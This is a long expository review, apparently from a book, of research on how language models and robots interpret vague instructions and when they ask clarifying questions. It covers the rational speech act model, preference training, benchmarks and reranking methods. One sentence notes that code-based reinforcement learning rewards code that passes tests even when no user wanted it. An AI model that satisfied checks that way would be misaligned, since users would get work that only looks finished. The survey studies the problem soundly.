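People take the stakes into account, though less than the theory suggests. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 125 people to play roles such as a bartender whose customer says, "What drinks do you have?" The bartender could list everything, list only the soft drinks or only the cocktails, or ask what the customer felt like. When the list was long, participants asked more often when they didn't know the customer's taste. When it was short, not knowing made no clear difference to how often they asked, and they were more likely to list everything.

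The researchers explain this with *expected regret*, the average gap between the best action available now and the best action with full knowledge. This is the value of a question that would settle everything. Their model gives the right partial list a value of 1, the wrong one 0, and a complete list 1 minus the effort of reciting it. It then makes asking more likely as regret rises:

P(ask) = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ × (expected regret − c)))

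The parameter τ controls how sharply people respond to regret, and c is the level of regret at which they are equally likely to ask or act. With the average fitted values, the bartender asks about 62% of the time when the list is long and the customer's taste is unknown, and 49% when the taste is fairly clear. When the list is short, the bartender asks 44% of the time in both cases, because reciting the list is quick and suits every customer.

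A second experiment used requests, which are closer to what assistants receive. Participants read scenarios such as a friend saying "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets, and rated how likely they were to do various things. Ratings for asking rose by 20 points out of 100 when a request had two possible readings instead of one, but didn't rise further with three. Higher stakes, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, raised the ratings by only 4.5 points. This effect may have been so small because the stakes were hypothetical. People may also treat any real ambiguity as a reason to consider asking, and weigh the stakes only roughly.

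### Two speakers who leave things out

Whether to ask also depends on who is speaking, because some people leave out only what the listener can infer, while others forget to include details. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) designed a game called Build What I Mean to test whether language models adapt to this difference. A model builds structures from coloured blocks by following instructions from two speakers, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa. Each gives 20 instructions, 12 of which leave out a colour or a number.

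One instruction asks for a stack of three blue blocks and then says to "stack two blocks" to the left of it. Most people would assume that the two blocks are also blue. Such assumptions are always right when the speaker is Pia, but when it is Lisa they are right for only 4 of the 12 incomplete instructions. The model receives the intended structure after each attempt, so it can learn how reliable such assumptions are for each speaker.

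A correct structure earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The model can ask one question per structure, with a 5-point deduction, and the answer is reliable. Asking and then building correctly therefore earns 5 points. A guess that is right with probability p earns 20p − 10 on average, which exceeds 5 only if p is above 0.75. Guessing earns 10 points each time with Pia but loses about 3 on average with Lisa. A perfect builder who knew both speakers from the start would ask Lisa 12 questions and Pia none, for a total of 340 points. The same builder would earn 280 by asking both speakers every time and 240 by never asking.

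The results for the three models are below. The last column applies the scoring rules to the other figures.

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures | Points per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% | 225 |

None of the models adjusted its questions much to the speaker. GPT-5.1 asked one question in four sessions. Gemini asked both speakers about nearly every incomplete instruction and ended with fewer points than GPT-5.1, although it built more structures correctly. Gemini still got 14% of the structures wrong after asking for almost all the missing information, so some of its errors must have had another cause. Claude scored highest, but lost over 40 points per session by asking questions of a speaker it could have trusted.

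The models had enough evidence to tell the speakers apart. In a separate experiment without questions, they rated their confidence in each structure from 1 to 4. For incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1's ratings were 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, while Gemini's were 0.28 lower and Claude's 0.1. GPT-5.1's confidence therefore best reflected the speaker, yet it was the model that almost never asked questions. When Bila and colleagues asked the models to compare the speakers, the models said that Lisa left out more. Both speakers had actually left out the same amount, but a listener could fill Pia's gaps more safely.

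People who played an earlier version distinguished the speakers better. Half of them asked at least one question, and these 40 people asked questions about 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's. They lost no points for asking and received no answers, so their question counts aren't directly comparable with the models'. Their questions show that they trusted Lisa less, but not that they would have been good at weighing lost points against the benefit of an answer.

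The benchmark is also small, with four sessions per model, and all three developers have since released newer models, so its scores are a poor guide to what current assistants would do. But GPT-5.4-mini was reluctant to ask in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests, which suggests that the problem wasn't confined to GPT-5.1. An assistant with an explicit speaker model could estimate for each user how often the obvious assumption is right, and ask whenever that estimate fell below 0.75.

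### Training a model to ask better questions

Developers can also train a model to ask useful questions without giving it a formula. Pranav M R and colleagues did this with requests for images. They started with very detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between 1 and 15 details from each, and had a language model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. Another language model played a user who knew the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. The assistant then wrote its own description, and its reward was the share of the missing details that it had recovered:

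Reward = missing details in the final description / all missing details

The assistant, a fairly small model called Qwen3-8B, had 32 conversations about each request during training. The training method reinforced conversations that recovered more details than the average for that request. Most of the 32 recovered the details that were easy to guess, so those details earned little credit, and the model learned mainly from questions that uncovered harder ones.

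Real users often lose patience, so the researchers trained a second version with simulated users who could stop answering at any point. If the assistant had ten questions, such a user had a 35% chance of stopping by the fifth. An assistant trained this way should learn to ask its most valuable questions first.

With a patient simulated user, the untrained model recovered 28% of the missing details, compared with 78% for the version trained with patient users and 76% for the version trained with impatient users. When they couldn't ask questions, the untrained model and the patient-trained version each recovered about 14%, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses. Training with impatient users had no clear advantage over training with patient ones, even when the test users were impatient. In that test, the version trained with impatient users recovered 66% of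 the details and the other version recovered 69%.

The training didn't teach the assistant when to stop asking questions. The assistant always asked one question per missing detail, for as long as the user kept answering, and the reward included no penalty for taking up the user's time. When the trained models could choose when to stop, they usually stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

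Pranav M R and colleagues then tested the version trained with patient users on 76 people. Each participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. They did this three times with the trained assistant and three times with the untrained one. On average, people answered 2.8 questions per image with the trained assistant and 4.9 with the untrained one, and they finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. The images also came out closer to the photographs with the trained assistant. Answering its questions raised a similarity score (maximum 1) by 0.016, compared with 0.009 for the untrained one.

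The trained assistant asked fewer questions, but the average conversation grew from 195 words to 267 because its questions were about 21 words longer and drew longer answers. The study didn't measure whether participants found this more or less tiring. Participants could also see the photograph throughout, whereas many users have only a rough idea of what they want until someone asks. The assistant never had to decide between asking and acting, because it asked a question every turn until the participant chose to stop.

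## How language models learn to interpret instructions

A language model learns to interpret instructions during training, which usually has several stages. Each stage provides a different kind of evidence about what people want.

### From predicting text to passing tests

In *pre-training*, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. People wrote most of that text for a purpose, and the purpose affects which words come next. In a transcript from a railway station, the clerk's reply to "When is the Windsor train?" depends on whether the passenger wants to board it or meet it. The best possible prediction weights each goal by its posterior:

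P(next words | text so far) = sum over goals of P(next words | goal, text so far) × P(goal | text so far)

A perfect predictor would therefore behave as if it had inferred the goal, although training doesn't require it to store that posterior anywhere. But accurate prediction isn't always helpful. A model with only pre-training may well follow "Delete the old one" with "No, wait!", because that might be the next line in a novel.

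In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers train the model to imitate good responses to instructions. The model learns to treat an instruction as something to carry out, and it also learns how the people who wrote the responses handled details the instructions left out. If they always chose a sensible time for the restaurant booking and never asked, the model will tend to do the same.

In *preference training*, raters choose between two responses to the same instruction, sometimes following the developer's written rules for interpreting requests. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers fit a *reward model* that predicts the raters' choices, then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. With either method, the model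 can learn that a literally correct response may still disappoint the person who asked.

Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as maths problems or code that must pass tests. This teaches them to work through long problems but gives them little evidence about users' unstated wishes. Task writers try to leave only one right answer, and code that passes the tests earns full reward even if no user would have wanted it.

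### Preference training as a speaker model

Preference training has a surprisingly close mathematical link to the rational speech act model. Developers usually want high rewards without letting the model drift too far from the base model they started with, because a model that chases reward alone can end up writing strange text. They therefore subtract a penalty for drift, with a weight λ, and maximise the average over the trained model's responses of:

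reward(response) − λ × log(Trained(response) / Base(response))

"Trained" and "Base" are the probabilities that the two models give to a response. Since the reward equals λ × log(exp(reward / λ)), the same quantity can be written as a single logarithm:

−λ × log(Trained(response) / (Base(response) × exp(reward(response) / λ)))

Dividing the bottom line by its total turns it into a probability distribution and changes the result only by a constant. The average logarithm is then a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It can't be negative, and it is zero only when they are identical. The best possible trained model is therefore:

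Trained(response) ∝ Base(response) × exp(reward(response) / λ)

Suppose that when told "Delete the old one", the base model deletes a folder 90% of the time and asks which folder the other 10%, and the reward for asking is higher by 1. At λ = 1, the trained model asks 23% of the time. At λ = 0.25, it asks 86% of the time, because the penalty is weaker and the reward has more influence.

Nguyen (2023), in *Language Models are Bounded Pragmatic Speakers*, points out that this formula describes a kind of pragmatic speaker. A *bounded pragmatic speaker* can't consider everything it could say, so it uses a base speaker to suggest likely words and a model of the listener to judge them:

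Speaker(words | intention) ∝ Base(words | intention) × Listener(intention | words)

In RLHF, the base model generates candidate responses, and exp(reward / λ) takes the place of the listener in the rational speech act model. The base probability corresponds to that model's cost term, since both favour words that are easy to produce. Nguyen finds the match surprising because nobody designed RLHF with it in mind. *CRAFT* (2026) extends the framework to several agents who each have only part of the information.

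The analogy has a serious limit as an account of interpreting instructions, because it treats the assistant as the speaker and the person who judges its response as the listener. When the assistant interprets "Delete the old one", the user is the speaker. The formula has no term for how likely a user who wanted to delete old photos would be to say "old" when they could have said "photos". A reward model may still favour the right folder, but only because it has learned which responses raters prefer.

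The reward also covers only one intention. Nguyen pictures a real listener as a table with a row for every intention and a column for every utterance. The reward model has only one of those rows. It might score a summary 6 out of 10 without indicating whether a reader would find it too long or inaccurate. It also predicts only the reader's immediate judgement, so a recipe could score well and still make someone ill. Nguyen accepts that language models may learn to reason about such things in other ways, for instance by imitating written records of human thought.

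Nguyen shows that any language model qualifies as a "bounded pragmatic speaker" if its own probabilities serve as both the base speaker and the listener. Multiplying the two squares each probability, which turns a 60–40 split into 69–31 but leaves the most likely response the same. Fitting the formula is therefore no evidence that a language model contains a separate model of a listener.

### When raters imagine different situations

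Raters who compare responses to "Delete the old one" have to imagine the rest of the situation. Suppose 60% imagine a user with backups and 40% imagine a user with none. Those who imagine backups value immediate deletion at 10 and a clarifying question at 7, since the question is a small nuisance. The others also value the question at 7, but they value immediate deletion at −50 because it could destroy the only copy of the photos.

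On average, immediate deletion is worth −14 and asking is worth 7. But 60% of the raters prefer immediate deletion, so a reward model trained on their choices will score it higher. Under the usual assumption that raters follow the softmax rule with α = 1, the difference in reward is log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. It would be the same if the cautious raters valued immediate deletion at 6 instead of −50, because a comparison records which response someone prefers but not how strongly.

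Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects raters' choices but isn't available to the reward model *hidden context*. They prove that if raters compare all pairs of responses equally often, the reward model will rank the responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule that here scores each response by the average probability that a rater prefers it to another response.

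The ranking therefore depends on which responses the developers include. Suppose they add a refusal to the comparisons. Raters who imagine backups prefer deleting, then asking, then refusing. The other raters prefer asking, then refusing, then deleting.

| Response | Preferred to deletion | Preferred to asking | Preferred to refusing | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
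| Ask first | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refuse | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Asking now ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind about asking or deleting. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

One example from the research is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Preference training would make the chatbot mention the grants less, which would greatly harm the few students who need them.

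Pooling raters' judgments is sometimes harmless. If the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, the reward model will usually rank responses by their average value. The Borda count also gives less weight to extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this could be an advantage, since catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The damage is greatest when a few people have a lot at stake and the instruction doesn't identify them. If the user had mentioned the backups, the reward model could have learned to score the responses differently.

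They propose having the reward model predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful responses were and others how harmless. In one version of the method, the text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on the helpfulness judgements, 77% when it was trained only on the harmlessness judgements, and 53% when it was trained on both. The lower figure correctly indicated that the scores also depended on something not in the text. An assistant could ask for clarification when the range of scores is wide. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, also criticise methods that assume raters are alike and rely on two-way comparisons, and argue for three-way comparisons.

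### What the tests of pragmatic ability found

An early study, *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* by Ruis and colleagues (2023), suggested that models learn to recognise implied meanings mainly from fine-tuning. Only models fine-tuned on individual examples of instructions did significantly better than chance. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, identify two weaknesses in that study. It tested only whether models could interpret replies as "yes" or "no", and many of the successful models were commercial ones whose training the public couldn't inspect.

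Yu and colleagues instead tested 22 open models saved at different stages of training. The models read two replies to the same remark and explained why someone would choose each one. For example, when asked "Are you going to the gym?", one colleague admits to having slacked off lately, while another jokes, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" GPT-4.1 compared the explanations with reference answers that GPT-4o had written and people had checked. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the model from the later stage.

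| Model | Fine-tuned over base | Preference-trained over fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 43.2% | 92.3% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 67.6% | 55.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 61.3% | 90.4% |

Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters already averaged about 6 out of 10, so much of the ability seems to come from pre-training. The later gains are harder to interpret because preference training rewards answers that graders like, and the grader here was a language model, GPT-4.1. Some of the improvement may therefore be in how the models write, although human ratings of a sample agreed fairly well with GPT-4.1's.

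Other evidence suggests that the early stages matter most. Murthy and colleagues used the model of polite speech to estimate how language models trade off kindness against information at different points in preference training. According to the Kempner Institute's *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, the largest shifts came early in that training, and the choice of base model and pre-training data had more lasting effects than the feedback dataset or the training method.

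*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tested models on a party game in which one player gives a clue to a number between 0 and 100 on a scale such as hot to cold. For the clue "early winter", the intended number was 70 and people's average guess was 76.3. The study used 100 such problems and 708 human participants. The best models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, guessed about as accurately as people did. The guesses of the best from each developer generally had a correlation above 0.9 with people's average guesses.

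However, the models' guesses varied much less than people's. Any number from 60 to 80 might be reasonable for "early winter", but models tended to put most of their probability on a few values. A good average guess is enough to win the game, but an assistant deciding whether to ask a clarifying question also needs to know how uncertain its guess is.

Models were worse at giving clues. When people guessed from clues written by Qwen3 32B, they were off by an average of 15.5 points, compared with 9.0 for clues written by people. Letting the model reason first reduced the error only to 14.2. Choosing among candidate clues by simulating how a listener would interpret them reduced it to 11.9 without such reasoning and 11.6 with it.

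A speaker's later remarks can also change what earlier ones imply. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, tested whether models recognise implicatures and drop them when the speaker cancels them. In one recorded phone call, a speaker says, "We're close to the golf course", which implies that the family plays there. The speaker later cancels that implication by adding that the house is taking up their time. The table compares people with the best model on each measure.

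| Task | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the implicature, invented dialogue | 91% | 81% |
| Recognise the implicature, real conversation | 78% | 60% |
| Recognise it and then revise it, invented dialogue | 90% | 76% |
| Recognise it and then revise it, real conversation | 72% | 40% |

All but one of the main models did worse than chance at recognising implicatures in real conversations. High scores elsewhere could also be misleading. Two models scored perfectly on implicatures from "some" to "not all" even when the researchers removed the sentence containing "some", so they were relying on what is usually true.

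GPT-5.4 kept its interpretation 96% of the time after an irrelevant remark, but changed it appropriately only 32% of the time after a remark that should have strengthened or cancelled it. The low figure may be partly due to the measurement. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues estimated GPT-5.4's probabilities from ten answers, so if all ten already agreed with the implicature, the estimate could not rise. The real conversations also provided only 50 items. Still, the result suggests that assistants may fail to adjust when users qualify an instruction after giving it.

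Reasoning at length doesn't reliably help models infer what a speaker means. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that thinking modes make models read "some" and "or" literally. A model might then read "some of these photos are duplicates" as leaving open that all of them are. That reading is right in most logic problems, so reinforcement learning on checkable tasks could encourage it, but turning on a thinking mode doesn't show which stage of training is responsible. Thinking did help in some of Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues' tests, where the best model on invented dialogue was GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned on.

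Models can also read too much into a remark. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026) paired remarks with pictures. Models sometimes found hidden requests in simple statements, but they also often took a remark as a plain description when a cluttered room or a troubled face suggested that the speaker wanted something done. In *PASK* (2026), models had to decide from a fragment of text and a user profile whether the user needed help. When help was needed, scores ranged from 18.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 83.3 for Gemini 3 Flash. Many models were good at either helping or staying silent, but not both.

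These mistakes affect assistants' actions as well as their answers to test questions. *Lost in the Request* (2026) found that email assistants performed worse when requests were phrased indirectly. This happened in all six combinations of model and system tested, and the drop was significant in five. GPT-5.6 Terra performed best on ordinary requests, but changes in style or dialect had a significant effect on it in 11 of 20 comparisons, compared with 8 for GPT-5.4-mini and 1 for Kimi-K2.6.

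### Telling a robot what you need

Robots provide a clear test because it is easy to check whether a robot has put the banana in the bowl. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, studied *vision-language-action models*, which learn to turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. They tested three such models on 120 simulated tasks, with ten attempts at each version of an instruction. The results below are for the strongest model, π0.5, when given instructions that dealt with each movement separately.

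| What the instruction gives | Success |
|---|---|
| The action, with objects and destinations named | 38.0% |
| The action, with objects and destinations described | 35.2% |
| The desired outcome | 33.5% |
| The action, with objects and destinations left out | 26.9% |
| Only what the person wants or needs | 22.8% |

"The banana should be in the bowl" works almost as well as "Pick up the banana and place it in the bowl." Success drops by 15.2 percentage points when the person states only a need, such as "I want to clear the table." Some of that drop may be unavoidable, since there is more than one way to clear a table and the test accepted only the intended result.

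Combining several movements in one phrase also caused problems, even when the instruction left nothing out. Telling π0.5 to put "all the yellow objects" in a bin, instead of listing each object, reduced success by 10.4 points on the tasks where such a phrase was possible.

People use such phrases more as tasks get longer. Xu and Wu showed 50 people videos of 15 tasks and asked how they would tell another person to do them. Instructions averaged 9.1 words for one movement and only 15.8 for three or more. The share of movements that people mentioned separately fell from 100% to 21%, and the share of details they named directly fell from 89% to 27%. They relied on the listener to work out the rest, which was hardest for the robots.

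Some failures had causes other than misinterpretation. π0.5 failed most of the time even with complete instructions, and giving another model, π0-FAST, one command at a time raised its success on multi-step tasks from 8.2% to 19.5%. Xu and Wu also note that these models learn from short, repetitive commands. The results show what happens when people speak differently from the training data. They are weaker evidence about chat assistants, which learn from far more varied language.

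### The case for and against learned interpretation

The main advantage of learning is its coverage. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' maze robot could consider only the four gems on its list, while a language model can respond to requests for a wedding speech or a tax form without anyone having listed those goals, the alternative phrasings or the effort each word takes. Learning also saves work when the model is used, because training stores the results of much of the comparison between goals and plans that an explicit model has to repeat for every request. Nguyen compares this to the way people make quick judgements about things that once took slow thought.

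The disadvantage is that no one can look up a language model's posterior. If the maze robot fetches the wrong key, its developers can check what probability it assigned to each gem and whether the prior, β or the list of plans caused the error. The developers of a language model that deletes the wrong folder can't easily tell whether it gave the other folder a probability of 40% or didn't include it as a possibility at all. Users can't tell either. Gvoždiak argues that users end up having to create the context the model needs, and that models can interpret context less well even as they receive more of it.

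Developers can ask a model how confident it is, but its answer may be only weakly related to its behavior, as with GPT-5.1 in the block-building game.

The probabilities a model gives to its own responses aren't a reliable substitute, partly because preference training can make them more extreme than the split among raters. Suppose the base model is equally likely to delete a folder or ask first, and 60% of raters prefer deletion, which gives deletion the reward advantage of 0.41. At λ = 1, the trained model deletes 60% of the time, matching the raters. At λ = 0.1, it deletes 98% of the time. The raters are still split 60 to 40, but a program that treated the 98% as its confidence that it had understood the user would easily pass the 85% threshold and delete the folder without asking.

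## Adding an explicit speaker model to a language model

Developers can add some of the explicit reasoning a language model lacks without losing its broad coverage. The simplest way is to have a second model score the language model's guesses about what the person means by how well they explain the person's words. More elaborate designs make the language model write down what the person wants before it acts, or give it a formal description of what the person believes and plans.

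A system that adds a speaker model usually also does more computation for each instruction, or gets more information in its prompt or training data. Either change could improve the results on its own, and only a few experiments separate these effects.

### Choosing among a follower's guesses

*Reranking* combines two models that learn from the same examples in opposite directions. A *follower* learns to predict actions from an instruction, and a speaker model learns to predict the instruction from the actions. When a new instruction arrives, the follower proposes several interpretations, and the system picks the one with the highest score:

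Score = w × log Speaker(words | interpretation) + (1 − w) × log Follower(interpretation | words)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much influence the speaker model has. Suppose a follower has mostly seen people delete photos, so it favours the old photos when given the instruction "Delete the old one". The speaker model uses the probabilities from the three-folder example at α = 1, except that it assigns a 1% chance to a speaker saying "old" when they mean the new invoices, because learned models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero.

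| Interpretation | Follower | Speaker | Score at w = 0.25 | Score at w = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the old photos | 0.55 | 1/3 | −0.72 | −1.07 |
| Delete the old invoices | 0.40 | 1/2 | −0.86 | −0.70 |
| Delete the new invoices | 0.05 | 1/100 | −3.40 | −4.52 |

Scores closer to zero are better. The system deletes the old photos at w = 0.25 and the old invoices at w = 0.95, and the choice switches at about w = 0.44. The system can't choose a folder that the follower never proposes, whatever the weight.

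At w = 1, the system picks the interpretation that a pragmatic listener with equal priors would find most likely. At lower weights the score is harder to interpret, because the follower's guess already depends on the words, so the score counts them twice. The score can rank interpretations, but a developer can't compare it with a threshold such as the 85% needed to delete a folder without asking.

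Andreas and Klein (2016), in *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, used reranking to produce descriptions rather than interpret them. Their system described one of two cartoon scenes so that a person could tell which one it was. A captioning model, given only the target scene, proposed 100 captions, and a listener model scored how well each would identify the target. People chose the right scene 81% of the time, compared with 69% for an earlier method and 64% for the captioning model alone. In a preliminary test, accuracy rose from 66% with one candidate caption to 75% with ten, 83% with 100 and 85% with 1,000. The extra candidates helped only because the listener model could choose among them.

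An assistant mostly needs the reverse, a listener with a model of the speaker. *Colors in Context* (2017) notes that developers can build one by inverting a speaker model, as in the formula above, or by adding another round of recursive reasoning. An inverted speaker model still compares the chosen words with alternatives, because its probabilities for all possible sentences add up to one. *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions* (Fried, Andreas and Klein, 2017) gives the example "walk along the blue carpet and you pass two objects". An ordinary follower passed two objects but went too far, ending at a sofa. The reranking system stopped earlier, because people would usually describe the longer route as "go to the sofa", which leaves little probability for any other description of it.

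In these virtual hallways, reranking raised accuracy on single sentences from 68.4% to 71.6%, and on whole sets of directions from 24.8% to 34.1%. It added about two percentage points in two tasks about moving objects or mixing liquids, and nothing in a third. Fried and colleagues then checked whether the gain came from using more models. Their follower was a group of ten networks, and reranking added ten speaker networks, so they compared this combination with twenty follower networks. Reranking was still more accurate by 3.1 points on single hallway sentences and by 0.5 to 1.9 points on the other three tasks. The speaker model therefore contributed something that extra followers didn't, although most of the remaining gains were small. The check left out whole sets of directions, where reranking had helped most.

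Fried, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, provide a cleaner comparison. Their system followed written directions, averaging 29 words, through photographs of real buildings, and succeeded if it stopped within three metres of the right place. In buildings it hadn't seen before, the results were:

| How the system chooses a route | Success |
|---|---|
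| The follower goes one step at a time | 24.6% |
| The follower searches up to 40 routes and keeps its own favourite | 30.5% |
| The speaker model helps choose among those routes | 39.3% |

Searching accounts for 5.9 points of the improvement and the speaker model for 8.8. The speaker model learned from the same human directions as the follower, so it added no new data. The researchers set w to 0.95, and using the speaker model alone worked nearly as well. With a better way of representing movements, the full system reached 53.5% in the final test, compared with 86.4% for people.

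The search assumes that the system can look along many routes before moving, and these percentages don't reflect the extra travel needed when it can't. For a competition that required physically plausible movement, the researchers had to change the search, and the average path grew from 11.6 metres to 1,257 metres. An assistant choosing between folders can compare them without touching them, but a robot may have to go down a corridor to find out what is there.

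### Telling the model about conversational norms

A developer can add a little structure to a language model without training by describing Grice's maxims in the prompt. Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (March 2025) tested this in *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration* with agents called *Lamoids*, built on GPT-4. The agents helped a person in the maze of keys, doors and gems that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had used for CLIPS.

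Before responding, a Lamoid with norms had to identify which maxim, if any, the instruction broke. Asking for one blue key when the task needs two breaks the maxim of quantity, and asking for a key that doesn't exist breaks quality. "Can you dance?" breaks relation because it is unrelated to the gems, and "unlock a red door" breaks manner if there are two identical red doors. The Lamoid was prompted to fill in the gap when an instruction was incomplete, and to ask for clarification in the other three cases.

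The Lamoid without norms used the same model and also reasoned step by step. Both prompts contained 14 worked examples and advice to consider the person's goals and beliefs. Across 25 mazes, each version received 55 instructions: 20 clear, 13 ambiguous, 11 impossible to carry out, 6 irrelevant and 5 incomplete.

| Measure | With norms | Without norms |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions | 95.3% | 74.7% |
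| Correct options when asking for clarification | 97.7% | 90.7% |
| Relevance of responses | 96.4% | 76.4% |
| Clarity of responses | 96.8% | 80.9% |
| Average length of responses, in characters | 228 | 401 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one for clarification options. When a person asked for "the red keys" and two red doors blocked the gem, the Lamoid with norms fetched two keys, while the one without them fetched one. The norms also led the Lamoid to mislabel three of the 20 clear instructions as incomplete.

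A gain of 20 points in correct actions is large, but the comparison doesn't show that Grice's theory produced it. In the version with norms, the worked examples also stated what was wrong with each instruction, and that label largely determined the right kind of response. A third prompt with plain labels such as "missing detail" and "no such object" would have shown whether the maxims mattered. The Lamoid with norms also had to write an analysis of the instruction first, which gave it more room to reason. The paper's first author scored all the responses, and two of the measures, relevance and clarity, closely match norms that only one version was told to follow.

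The Lamoids also use Grice's maxims mainly to check for faults, whereas Grice used them as premises for inferring what a speaker means. They count a request for one key as a violation when the plan needs two, although CLIPS treats it as an ordinary way to ask for help. The prompt also has no probabilities or measure of harm, so a Lamoid should ask about every ambiguous instruction, even if a wrong guess would be harmless.

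### Working out the intention before acting

*Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes FISER (Follow Instructions with Social and Embodied Reasoning), a method that makes the model commit to an interpretation before it plans any actions. In the paper's example, someone who has been putting books into a box says, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" FISER's first stage uses her earlier actions to infer a specific task, handing her a particular book. The second stage works out how to do it.

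The researchers tested FISER on HandMeThat, a set of household tasks described in text, with four levels of difficulty. Instructions at level 1 are unambiguous, and level 2 requires the robot to infer the person's goal from earlier actions. Level 3 also requires reasoning about the choice of words. If there are books all over the room but only one coat, and the coat is on the sofa with a book, "that from the sofa" probably means the book, because someone who wanted the coat could have said "the coat". At level 4, the available information isn't enough to determine what the person wants.

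The table gives success rates for GPT-4 Turbo and for small models trained from scratch on this benchmark. The tailored prompt for GPT-4 Turbo described the possible goals and included worked examples.

| Level | GPT-4 Turbo, plain prompt | Tailored prompt | With FISER | Small model, direct | Small model with FISER | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 82% | 80% | 77.7% | 89.0% | 100% |
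| 2 | 16% | 25% | 36% | 55.3% | 74.0% | 80% |
| 3 | 5% | 13% | 18% | 36.3% | 52.3% | 40% |
| 4 | 9% | 9% | 17% | 38.3% | 42.7% | 30% |

For GPT-4 Turbo, the tailored prompt raised the average by about seven points, and FISER added another five or six. FISER's gain could come from inferring the intention or just from reasoning step by step, because no version was tested that reasoned for as long about something else. Many failures had little to do with intentions. Even with every irrelevant object removed from the scene, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded less than 85% of the time. When it misread an intention, it often relied on general knowledge that didn't apply. In one case it handed a radish to someone making soup because some soups contain radishes, although this person's recipe didn't.

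The small models allow a better test because the version with FISER had slightly fewer parameters than the direct version (4.7 million against 5.1 million), so its higher average, 64.5% compared with 51.9%, didn't come from a bigger model. But only the FISER version learned from labels giving the right task for each instruction. A single network trained on those labels to learn both stages together averaged 59.2%. Over half of the gain came with the labels, and the rest came from training the two stages separately.

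Adding an earlier stage in which the model predicted the person's own wider goal raised success to 51.0% on vague requests (level 4) but lowered it to 72.0% on clear ones (level 1).

The small models with FISER beat people at levels 3 and 4, probably because they had learned from the benchmark's examples what its simulated people tend to want, not because they understood the requests better. That prior is legitimate for the benchmark but might be a poor one for a real household. An earlier system by Cao and colleagues inferred goals by explicit symbolic reasoning and needed much more hand-written knowledge. On comparable tasks, it succeeded 21–28% of the time, while the small model with FISER succeeded 28–90% of the time, depending on the level. The better design on this benchmark kept an explicit stage for the person's intention but learned how to carry it out.

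Another option is to enrich the description of the scene and let the model infer the intention itself. In October 2026, Hosseynzadeh and colleagues compared FISER with such a method, CEMIR (Context-Enriched Multimodal Intent Recognition). For each action the person had taken, one model wrote a description of the scene and another turned that description into a picture. HandMeThat already describes every relevant object in words, so the descriptions and pictures added no new facts.

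Neither method was clearly better. Across 400 tasks, GPT-5 succeeded 28.7% of the time with FISER and 29.1% with CEMIR, and the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, succeeded 8.8% and 9.6% of the time. The methods were compared for each model at each level, and none of the 16 differences was statistically significant. CEMIR's one promising result came at level 2, when Qwen was given pictures but no written descriptions. Qwen then succeeded 13.3% of the time with CEMIR and 6.0% with FISER, but the difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

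The study didn't test GPT-5 with a plain prompt, so it doesn't show whether FISER helps GPT-5. With FISER, GPT-5 succeeded at level 2 only 18% of the time, half as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo had in Wan and colleagues' tests. The studies used different samples of tasks and different worked examples, so this isn't a direct comparison of the models. But the gap suggests that the details of the prompt can matter at least as much as the intention stage.

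### Describing what the person believes

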